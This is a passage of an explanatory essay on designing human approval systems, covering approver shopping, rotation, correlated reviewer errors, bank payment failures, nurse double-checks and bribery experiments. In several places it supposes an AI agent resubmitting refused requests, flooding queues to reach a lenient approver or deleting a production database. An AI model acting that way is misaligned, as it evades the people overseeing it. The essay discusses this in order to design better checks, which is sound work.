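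Shaffer also compared nearly 3,000 mature banks across more than 300 metropolitan areas in 1990. Banks with more competitors nearby wrote off a larger share of their loans, and each additional competitor was associated with a bigger increase where there were few banks. He had predicted that the increase would shrink as the number of banks grew, because each application takes time and money and most borrowers give up after several rejections. An AI agent has much less reason to give up. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, since the number of banks and the other factors he included explained less than 2% of the variation in losses. He also acknowledges that something other than repeat applications may explain the pattern.

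The link appeared for business loans but not for consumer loans. Shaffer suggests this may be because lenders check consumers against the same credit-bureau records, so a second bank usually sees what the first one saw. In his model, a single test shared by twenty banks would need to be right only 53% of the time to produce the same rate of loan losses as twenty banks testing separately, each right 90% of the time.

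But the losses alone don't settle whether the banks should have refused more people. Household incomes grew faster during the 1980s in areas with more banks. Shaffer cannot show that the extra lending caused the growth, but some of the people a first bank rejects run good businesses. In one of his examples, where 80% of borrowers are good and the bad ones repay half of what they owe, a shared test must be right 53.5% of the time to earn the banks as much as their separate tests. If 90% are good and the bad ones repay 80%, it must be right almost 90% of the time. Stopping repeat applications is worth much more when bad requests are common and do a lot of damage.

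### The unilateralist's curse

A group can approve too much even if every member is careful and nobody keeps asking until someone says yes. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead.

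In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action. The estimate equals the true value V plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one person acts when V is negative is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four people the chance that somebody does is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The most optimistic person decides for the whole group, and in a larger group that person's estimate is likely to be further from the truth. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the prize the most.

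The reverse happens when any member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The most pessimistic member then decides, as in an approval system that requires unanimity.

One remedy is for each person to demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely, two people should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. An approver in an open pool could also become stricter as the pool grows. But this works only if everyone knows roughly how large the pool is and adjusts in the same way, because if only one approver becomes stricter, a requester can ask someone else. Letting one person decide is simpler. Bostrom and colleagues found that choosing that person by an arbitrary rule, such as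 picking the tallest, works nearly as well as the adjusted thresholds, and that a majority vote comes close to the best possible result.

They also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals whose contemporaries disapproved, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a general rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress. It argues that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm.

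Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often contain the damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch those side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. The same reasoning applies to approval systems, where one person's yes is a reasonable standard for letting an idea into a process with further checks, but a poor one for the last step before an irreversible payment or deletion.

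### Making a refusal final

The most direct remedy for approver shopping is to make the first refusal binding on every approver in the pool. The requester then gets only one answer, as with a single approver. The drawback is that an honest requester whose first approver refused by mistake can no longer ask someone else.

An appeal can recover most of that cost. The table uses the earlier example of a company that gains $80 from each honest invoice it pays and loses $80,000 on each fraudulent one, with one fraud per 1,000 invoices. Each approver is right 95% of the time, and the system assigns every approver except in the first row. The last column is the sum of the money lost to fraud and the gains lost by refusing honest invoices.

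| After a refusal, the requester may | Fraudulent invoices paid | Honest invoices refused for good | Expected loss per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask anyone else in a pool of ten | 40.1% | Almost none | $32,100 |
| Do nothing | 5% | 5% | $8,000 |
| Appeal once to another approver | 9.75% | 0.25% | $8,000 |
| Appeal once to a pair, both of whom must agree | 5.2% | 0.5% | $4,600 |

Making refusals final cuts the loss by three-quarters, even though the company turns away about 50 honest invoices in every 1,000. If a fraud cost less than about $11,400, the open pool would be better, because those 50 mistakes would cost more than the fraud prevented. Allowing an appeal to one more person gains nothing, as with the second approver in the earlier calculation. An appeal to a pair does better than a final refusal or an appeal to one person, and it adds only about 100 reviews per 1,000 invoices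 because most invoices never reach an appeal. These figures assume that the people hearing the appeal make independent mistakes.

A binding refusal should come from the approver assigned to the request. If the system notified all ten people and any of them could stop the payment for good, the process would become a unanimity rule, which produces many wrong refusals.

### Showing approvers the earlier refusals

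A milder remedy is to let the requester ask again but show the next approver who has already refused and why. With the same approvers and one bad request in 1,000, a request refused once has a 1.9% chance of being bad, rising to 27% after two refusals and 87% after three. Without a record of the refusals, a fourth approver would treat the request like any other. The true chances may be higher, because honest requesters are probably more likely to give up after a refusal.

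The record also shows when a second opinion isn't enough. One approval cancels one refusal, so an invoice with one of each is as risky as one nobody has read, and the company needs another approval before the invoice is worth paying.

Approvers can become too cautious when they share a record of refusals, but also when they have no record and suspect that a requester has already been refused elsewhere. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene argue that banks tighten their lending standards in downturns partly because more of their applicants may already have been rejected by other banks. The banks cannot tell which ones, so they are also stricter with first-time applicants. A shared record would at least limit the extra strictness to applicants who had been refused. It would still harm an honest supplier whose first refusal was a mistake, so an approver should be able to mark a refusal as corrected.

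The record is useful only if the system can use it to detect repeated requests. Matching the text of the justification would miss a reworded request, and matching the requester's name would have missed GAO's fictitious companies. For payments, the system could match the receiving bank account and add up recent requests to pay it, which would also catch an $80,000 invoice split into eight parts. The system should also allow only one open request at a time for the same action. Otherwise, a requester who asks every approver at once will get an answer before the record contains any refusals.

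### Limits on asking again

A company can also cap the number of attempts. In the pool with one careless approver, a limit of three attempts reduces a requester's success rate from 58% to 20% if they ask people at random. But a requester who knows whom to ask first still succeeds 52% of the time, so a cap works much better if the requester cannot choose the approvers.

A demand for new evidence, unlike a cap, hinders dishonest requesters more than honest ones. The two ethics boards that stopped GAO's study did so by asking for documents that a real manufacturer would have had. A company could similarly accept a refused invoice again only if it comes with the specific evidence the approver asked for, such as confirmation from the supplier's known telephone number. An honest supplier can usually provide this within a day, while a fraudster has to forge it or give up. The new request should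 normally go to the person who refused the first one, because they know what was missing. The requester still needs a way to appeal to someone else if that person was wrong.

The remaining option is a smaller pool, which raises the chance that no approver is available. Suppose each approver is away one day in five, independently of the others. With three approvers, nobody is available on 0.8% of days, and a shopper succeeds 14% of the time. With ten, there are almost no such days, but the shopper succeeds 40% of the time. Holidays tend to coincide, so a pool of three will have nobody available on more than 0.8% of days. A company that needs many approvers for cover can still make only a few available for each request, provided that the system chooses them rather than the requester.

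## Random assignment and rotation of approvers

When the approval system chooses the approver, a requester cannot pick the most lenient one. How much this helps depends on whether the requester can predict the choice and how long the same approver keeps handling the same requester. Organisations often use "rotation" to mean assignment by the system, unpredictable assignment, or a limit on how long an approver handles the same requester, but these address different problems.

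### Selection, predictability and tenure

Preventing requesters from choosing their approver stops approver shopping, at least for requests they can make only once.

An assignment is predictable if the requester knows in advance who will decide. Suppose a company publishes a rota that gives each approver one week on duty. The requester can't choose the approver, but can hold back a fraudulent invoice until a careless one is on duty. Someone who wants to bribe or threaten an approver also needs to know who it will be and have time to reach them. If the approver is drawn at random after the request arrives, there is little chance to do this, especially if the system hides the approver's name.

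Tenure is how long one approver deals with one requester. Over months, the approver may come to trust the requester, stop reading its requests closely or start trading favours with it. An approver who has already let several bad payments through also has a reason not to draw attention to them. Limits on tenure address these problems. Customs administrations, for example, regularly move officers between offices to combat corruption, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

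The table uses the earlier pool of ten approvers, in which one careless approver lets through half of all bad requests and the other nine each let through 2%. It compares a fraudster who submits one false invoice with one who submits ten different ones, assuming that approvers judge each invoice separately.

| How the system chooses the approver | One false invoice succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
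|---|---|---|
| Published rota, and the fraudster waits for the careless approver | 50% | 99.9% |
| One random draw, then the same approver for all the fraudster's invoices | 6.8% | 26% |
| A new random draw for each invoice | 6.8% | 51% |

The published rota is no better than letting the fraudster choose the approver. Both random systems let through an average of 0.68 false invoices out of ten. With a permanent approver, nine fraudsters in ten face a careful person and usually fail, while the tenth gets about half of the invoices paid. But if a new approver is drawn for each invoice, every fraudster has a chance of reaching the careless one.

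If one successful attempt is enough to do serious damage, as when an AI agent deletes a production database, constant rotation nearly doubles the risk over ten attempts. This assumes that each approver's error rate stays the same under every system. The case for rotation is that it changes how people behave, and several experiments have tested whether it does.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the state regulator to change this arrangement.

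The state already barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, but the factory chose the next firm, so a reputation for leniency still brought in business. Factories under this system paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 rupees for a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the required measurements.

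The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

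Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

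About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new system than in the control group, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. This estimate is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory the researchers had assigned to it than at one under the other system, so better auditors don't explain the improvement in reporting.

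### How much random assignment contributed

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checked their work. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples.

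The evidence on the other parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the treatment group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to existing trends. The payments started everywhere at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at factories that had chosen them, which suggests that repeat checks help even when the requester selects the auditor.

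The team that runs an AI agent may employ the agent's approver or influence their promotion. If a sales team wants its agent's contracts approved and also decides the approver's bonus, choosing the approver at random from that team doesn't remove the conflict of interest. A company copying the Gujarat package would draw approvers from outside the team, give them enough time to check each request, and have someone else re-examine a random sample of their approvals.

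### Laboratory experiments on bribery

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate staff in areas prone to corruption. Abbink tested the idea in an experiment with students in Bonn, reported in *Staff Rotation* (1999; final version 2004).

Each pair consisted of a "firm" and a "public official", although the instructions used neutral language. In each of 30 rounds, the firm could offer the official a bribe of up to nine points, and the official received three times the amount the firm paid. The official then chose between an honest option, which gave each player 36 points, and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took three points from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

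Abbink matched firms and officials at random in every round, whereas an earlier experiment had kept the same pairs together for all 30 rounds. The average bribe offered fell from 2.93 points to 1.65, and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Officials didn't reject bribes noticeably more often, but they were less likely to do anything in return. A firm that doesn't expect to meet the same official again can't reward a favour with another bribe, so the official has less reason to do the favour.

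In Abbink's experiment, players changed partners every round and never knew whom they were facing, so rotation combined very short tenure with complete unpredictability. An office that rotates its approvers every six months, and where people know who the approvers are, should expect a smaller effect.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often under rotation. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes, but the effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to return the favour for any bribe they accepted. Rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted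 fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) contradicted Abbink's result, finding that bribery was less common without rotation. The time between rotations made no difference.

Mugellini, Della Bella and colleagues (2021), in *Public sector reforms and their impact on the level of corruption*, combined 29 randomised studies from 2007 to 2018, 25 of them from laboratories. Measures such as audits and fines reduced corruption. Organisational and cultural reforms, which include staff rotation, had no statistically significant effect as a group, though Mugellini and colleagues note that short experiments may miss changes that take years. Combinations worked better than single measures, which fits the results from Gujarat. Rotation looks more useful as a supplement to checking than as a replacement for it.

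### Loan officers who expect a successor

Field evidence on tenure comes from a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each loan officer recommended how much to lend to particular firms and rated each firm's risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5 (worst). An officer who had recommended a loan therefore had a reason to hide that it was going bad.

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses a bank's rotation policy to study records covering 1,248 firms and 100 officers. The policy recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. Officers could anticipate reassignment, because 58% of the relationships that reached 34 months ended within the next three months.

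At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, firms rated 2 were no longer any more likely to default than firms rated 1, once the researchers had allowed for other banks' ratings of the same firms. By the end of the third year, the difference was 28 percentage points. A computer-generated risk score based on financial statements and repayment records did not get better at predicting default over the same period, so the firms had probably not become easier to judge.

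The officers' ratings improved even in relationships that continued past the three-year mark, so the prospect of a successor was enough to make them more honest. Part of the explanation is that an officer who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms, but the damage to the officer's career was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem. Rotation had no such effect on the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already established.

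Predictability helped here because officers knew roughly when someone else would see their work and reported problems beforehand. A company can get the same benefit by announcing when each approver will hand over, while still drawing the approver for each new request at random so that requesters can't time a request to reach a particular approver.

The successor also has to look at the old decisions. At the bank, this happened automatically because the new officer inherited the loans. Someone who takes over an AI agent's payment requests will see only the new ones unless the company asks them to review a sample of the payments their predecessor approved.

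### Mandatory leave

Banks also use short absences to expose hidden problems. American bank supervisors have long advised that employees in sensitive positions spend at least two consecutive weeks away from work each year. A colleague does the job in the meantime. Some frauds, such as moving money between customers' accounts to hide a shortfall, need constant attention and may come to light when the fraudster can't log in. The absence achieves little if the employee keeps remote access or the work waits for their return.

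Most of the evidence that mandatory leave reduces fraud is correlational. In surveys of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, organisations that require leave or job rotation tend to report smaller losses and faster detection. But organisations that enforce such rules probably have better controls in general, and the surveys include only frauds that were discovered. The Argentine study is stronger evidence that people disclose more when they expect a colleague to take over, but it concerns bad loans rather than theft.

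A company can easily test its approval system when an approver goes on leave. If a supplier's invoices nearly always pass under the regular approver and often fail under the stand-in, the company should review the earlier approvals. The difference doesn't prove wrongdoing, because the stand-in may know less about the supplier.

### Lost knowledge, delays and uneven workloads

An approver who has dealt with a supplier for years may notice that an invoice is unusually large or arrives at the wrong time of month. A newcomer may miss this, or reject a legitimate invoice that the previous approver would have recognised.

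Rotation can also weaken responsibility. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that compulsory rotation of loan officers hurt performance when decisions depended on soft information, such as an impression of a borrower's honesty. If a loan goes bad after a handover, the bank can't tell whether the first officer or the successor is to blame, so both have less reason to try. An approval system can reduce this problem by requiring approvers to record what they checked, such as which phone number they called and who answered.

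Random draws distribute work unevenly. If a company sends 50 requests a day to ten approvers, each receives five on average, but on about half of all days at least one person will receive nine or more. Sending each request to whoever has the shortest queue would spread the work more evenly, but a requester who can see the queues could submit harmless requests until the careful approvers are busy and the careless one is next. An AI agent could do this in seconds. A safer method is to draw at random from everyone whose queue is below a reasonable limit.

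Assignment also causes delays. If each approver is away one day in five, a system that ignores absences sends a fifth of requests to someone who cannot answer that day. Drawing only from the people at work solves this, but lets the requester also influence the choice by timing the request. If the careless approver is one of only two working on a Friday in August, a fraudster's chance of success rises from 6.8% to 26%. The system could hold large or irreversible requests until enough approvers are back.

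### When the requester can wait or try again

Random assignment protects a request properly only if the requester gets a single draw. If the requester can see the approver's name and cancel before anyone decides, they can keep resubmitting until the system picks the careless approver, which takes ten draws on average. The false invoice then has a 50% chance of approval, and the record contains no earlier refusals.

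Hiding the name prevents this, but a requester can still resubmit after each refusal. If a newly drawn approver judges each attempt afresh, a false invoice has a 76% chance of approval within twenty attempts. Rotation over longer periods has the same weakness, because a fraudster refused in March can try again in April, when somebody else is on duty.

The system should link each approver's assignment to the underlying action, not to the request form. For a payment, it could send every request involving the same receiving account to the same approver until that person decides, even if the requester cancels and starts again. A refusal should also stand after the approver rotates out, or each handover will give the requester another chance at approval.

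Drawing two approvers at random and requiring both to agree would also help. In the pool with one careless approver, it would reduce the chance of success over ten attempts from 51% to 2.3%, if the two approvers make mistakes independently.

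## Why a second approver often adds less than expected

The earlier calculation, in which an assigned pair let through only 0.25% of bad requests, assumed that the two approvers' mistakes were unrelated. Real pairs usually do worse, because colleagues tend to miss the same things, rely on each other's work and sometimes break the rules together.

### Maker-checker in a bank payment

Suppose a customer asks a bank to send $80,000 to a supplier. The maker, an employee in payment operations, enters the supplier's name, account number and the amount into the bank's system, which holds the payment as pending. The checker logs in under a different account, compares the entry with the customer's original instruction, and either approves it or sends it back. If the maker then changes anything, the checker has to review the entry again. Once the checker approves, the system sends the payment. Later,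 other staff reconcile the accounts by comparing the money that moved with the money that should have moved.

Banks differ in how much they ask of the checker. In a strict version, the checker retypes the amount and account number from the customer's instruction without seeing the maker's entry, and the system compares the two. In a looser version, the checker looks over the maker's completed screen and clicks a button. The looser version still makes it hard for a maker to steal alone, but it is weaker against honest mistakes because the checker starts from the maker's answer. The log may show two names and two times in either case.

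### The arithmetic of correlated errors

Let p be the chance that an approver lets a bad request through, and let ρ be the correlation between two approvers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Both approve a bad request with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each approver misses 5% of bad requests (p) and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 (ρ), the chance that both miss a bad request is 1.7%, almost seven times the 0.25% for unrelated errors. If one approver misses a bad request, the chance that the other misses it too is p + ρ(1 − p), or 33.5%. The second approver therefore stops only about two-thirds of the bad requests that the first missed, despite stopping 95% of bad requests overall.

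| Correlation between errors | Both approve a bad request | Share of one approver's misses that the other stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | None |

Correlation also reduces the harm that a second approver does to honest requesters. If wrong refusals have the same 5% rate and the same correlation of 0.3, requiring both people to approve means that 8.3% of good requests are refused, compared with 9.75% if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, the pair makes the same decisions as one person but takes twice the staff time.

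Approvers' errors can be correlated even if they never meet. Suppose one fraudulent invoice in ten is a skilled forgery that fools 40% of approvers, and the other nine are crude and fool about 1%. Each approver then misses about 5% of frauds, but a pair misses about 1.6%, nearly all of them skilled forgeries. A third approver lowers this to about 0.64%, still about fifty times the rate expected if three approvers each missed 5% independently.

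### Why two people make the same mistake

Approvers who took the same training know the same warning signs and will probably overlook the same new trick. They may also work from the same evidence, such as a summary the requester wrote.

Deference is another cause. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their review of 14 studies, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, that junior nurses may hesitate to question medicine a senior colleague has prepared. A junior approver may likewise hesitate to question a payment with a director's name on it.

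People also put in less effort when they share a task, because each expects the other to catch any problem. Psychologists call the lower effort social loafing and the weaker sense of duty behind it diffusion of responsibility. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows mathematically that, because of this, adding people can make a system less reliable.

The remaining cause is collusion, where both approvers know the request is bad. Better training doesn't prevent this, and pairing approvers may encourage it.

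### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the loan's full outstanding principal, which was not due until 2023, according to a case summary by the legal database Midpage (2022). Three people had handled the payment before it left, under a procedure Citibank called "six-eye" approval.

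The trial court's findings explain how all three missed the error. Revlon was paying interest to all its lenders while moving some of them into a different loan. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. Staff had to change three settings to send the principal there. A contractor in India changed only the one labelled "principal", and a second contractor checked the entry. A Citibank manager in Delaware then gave the final approval, writing that the principal was going to the wash account.

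All three people believed that the one setting was enough, though the software's manual listed three settings. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave.

Citibank noticed the error the next day and recovered about $385 million. Some lenders refused to return the rest, and the trial court ruled in their favour in 2021. The ruling would have cost the bank $500 million, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022), but an appeals court overturned it in 2022.

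If three people each miss 5% of errors independently, all three miss the same one about once in 8,000 times. At Citibank, the three reviewers checked the entry against the same mistaken belief about how the software worked, so the second and third reviews added almost nothing. Somebody who knew nothing about the settings could have caught the error by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million that Revlon owed.

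### The $81 trillion credit

This kind of comparison caught a later mistake at the same bank. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The employee handling the payment and a second official assigned to check it before processing both missed the error, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after it posted. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

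The third employee looked at separate evidence, the account balances, instead of reviewing the same request again. An $81 trillion error is hard to miss there, even for someone who has never seen the payment form. But such a check comes after the event. It worked because the money had only moved between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. The bank also told Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. When an AI agent deletes a database or pays a fraudster abroad, a check 90 minutes later may be too late.

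Errors this large are very rare, but smaller ones got past Citigroup's approvers repeatedly. Lake writes that an internal report listed ten near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. These counts exclude the mistakes that checkers stopped beforehand, so they don't measure how often the second person helps.

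### When each person relies on the other

Laboratory researchers can measure what a second person adds because they know how many errors there are to find. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner who had the same task. Those with a partner each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, so the pair did no better than one person. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair outperformed one person.

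A drop of that size could make two good approvers worse than one. Suppose a person working alone catches 95% of bad requests. If sharing the task makes each of two approvers catch a quarter fewer, each catches about 71%. Together they let through 8.3% of bad requests, compared with 5% for one person working alone, even though their errors are otherwise unrelated. The pair does better only if a person working alone catches less than about 89%, because weaker approvers leave more for a colleague to find. Payment approvers may relax less than the people in this experiment did, but a designer who assumes they won't relax at all is probably overestimating the benefit of a second approver.

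### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Hospitals have studied double-checking more directly than banks have. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, each nurse compares the medicine with the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying, "This is five milligrams, do you agree?"

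The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Only three of its 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. At those rates, nurses have to double-check nearly 1,200 medicines to prevent one error.

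The largest observational study suggests why the benefit is hard to find. Researchers at a Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of them, but the nurses did one for only 36 (1%) and a primed check for 92.5%. Including minor departures from procedure, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that two nurses had checked and 71 per 100 doses without a complete double-check. The study therefore found no benefit from primed checks and had too few independent checks to judge those.

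Skipped checks don't explain this, since over nine in ten doses involved a second nurse. Each check took the second nurse about 6.4 minutes, which added up to 133 hours a day across the hospital. A nurse in the ethnographic study *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* explained why repeating the whole process for a familiar medicine seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

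Nurses in the Sydney hospital sometimes chose to double-check when the policy didn't require it. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have a reason to ask for help. But the nurses didn't choose these doses at random, so the doses may have differed in other ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

Two simulations give better evidence, because the researchers planted the errors and assigned the type of check at random. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked noticed a planted dosing error, compared with 2 of 22 when one nurse checked. Two nurses did better than one, but most pairs still missed the error.

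A larger simulation, published in March 2026, tested independent checks. In it, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked alone and in pairs, in random order, with 640 opportunities to find an error. One nurse found 66.3% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently found 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated and both had worked as hard as they did alone, they would have found about 89%, so the second nurse added about half the expected improvement. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, although some of the shortfall came from reduced effort.

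The benefit of a second checker depended on experience. Nurses with at least five years of practice found 82.5% of errors in pairs and 63.2% alone. Those with less experience found 67% in pairs and 73% alone, a difference that could be chance. The less experienced nurses also found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, presumably because they expected the second nurse to catch what they missed. Independent double-checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

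Some researchers in this field now want to end compulsory double-checking. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, they describe a hospital that dropped it for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay among 4,417 children over 40 months. The result is encouraging, but deaths from medication errors are too rare for such a study to rule out a small increase in them. The case for ending primed checks is much stronger than the case for ending independent ones.

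### Bribery with one official and with two

Anti-corruption guides often recommend the four-eyes principle, reasoning that a briber must then corrupt two people instead of one. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich and found that a second official made corruption more common.

In each round, a briber could offer up to 12 points, and the experimenter tripled whatever the briber gave. The official could reject the money, or accept it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 points, gave the briber 16 and took 24 from outsiders. An official who accepted the money but refused the favour kept the bribe at no further cost, and outsiders lost only 4. The outsiders were other participants in some sessions and the charity Doctors without Borders in others. The instructions used neutral language,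 and everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds.

In half of the sessions, two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, the corrupt choice went through only if both wanted it, so either official could veto it.

| Who decided | What each official received | Average bribe offered | Corrupt deals completed |
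|---|---|---|---|
| One official, with one briber | The whole tripled bribe | 3.18 | 25% |
| One official per offer, in a group of two bribers and two officials | The whole tripled bribe | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials together, with one briber | The whole tripled bribe each | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials together, with two bribers | Half of each tripled bribe | 4.15 | 42% |

If the two officials had decided independently, and each had been as corruptible as an official acting alone, they would have completed about 6% of deals (25% of 25%). Perfect correlation between their decisions (ρ = 1) would have raised that only to 25%, because each could veto a deal, so the pair could never approve more often than either would individually. The actual rate was higher, so deciding together must have changed what the officials were willing to do.

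### How the veto failed

About half of all the corrupt deals that pairs completed began with one of the two officials opposed. When each official received the whole bribe, both initially favoured the corrupt deal in 24% of transactions, both opposed it in 44%, and they disagreed in 32%. If those first choices had been final, corruption would have been about as common as with one official. Instead, 73% of the disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. When the officials shared the bribe, both initially favoured the deal in 22% of transactions, and 53% of disagreements ended in a corrupt deal.

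The two officials' first choices were also correlated before any discussion, presumably because a large bribe tempted both at once. The correlation was about 0.33 with whole bribes and 0.20 with shared ones, close to the 0.3 used earlier.

Schikora also sorted the 132 statements that the officials exchanged. More than half argued for trading favours to make more money, while only 12% mentioned the harm to outsiders. When someone mentioned this harm, a colleague usually argued for continuing the deal, and 82% of those exchanges ended in corruption. A veto protects outsiders only if the people who hold it keep using it, and many of these officials stopped using theirs after a short conversation.

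Because the game was repeated, a briber who got nothing in return could stop paying in the next round, so an official who wanted more bribes had to be reliable. Pairs were better at this than individuals. Schikora estimated that a bribe of 9 points succeeded 60–64% of the time with one official and 80–89% of the time with two. A bribe of 3 points succeeded 19–20% of the time with one official and 15–17% with two. The pairs encouraged bribers to pay more by refusing small bribes and rewarding large ones.

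Two approvers would have much less opportunity to do this if they were newly chosen for each request, couldn't talk, and didn't expect to meet the requester again. In Abbink's experiment on rotation, changing partners every round greatly reduced both bribes and favours. Schikora's results also come from only 28 pairs of officials, who played for small sums and had no job or reputation to lose. They show that a second official can make corruption worse, but not that one would do so in a typical bank.

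### Other experiments on joint dishonesty

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) obtained a similar result in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*. Groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether they were offering or receiving bribes. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. All-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, while mixed groups were the most corrupt in China, so the results don't support a simple rule about who should sit on a panel.

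In another experiment, the second person was on the briber's side, as when a company requires two managers to agree on a payment to an official. Adding that person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated, so repetition doesn't always help colluders.

Shared profit seems to matter a great deal. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that number of euros. Honest pairs would match 16.7% of the time, but these pairs reported a match 81.5% of the time. People who played both parts alone reported a match 55% of the time, so many cheated alone, but more did with a partner.

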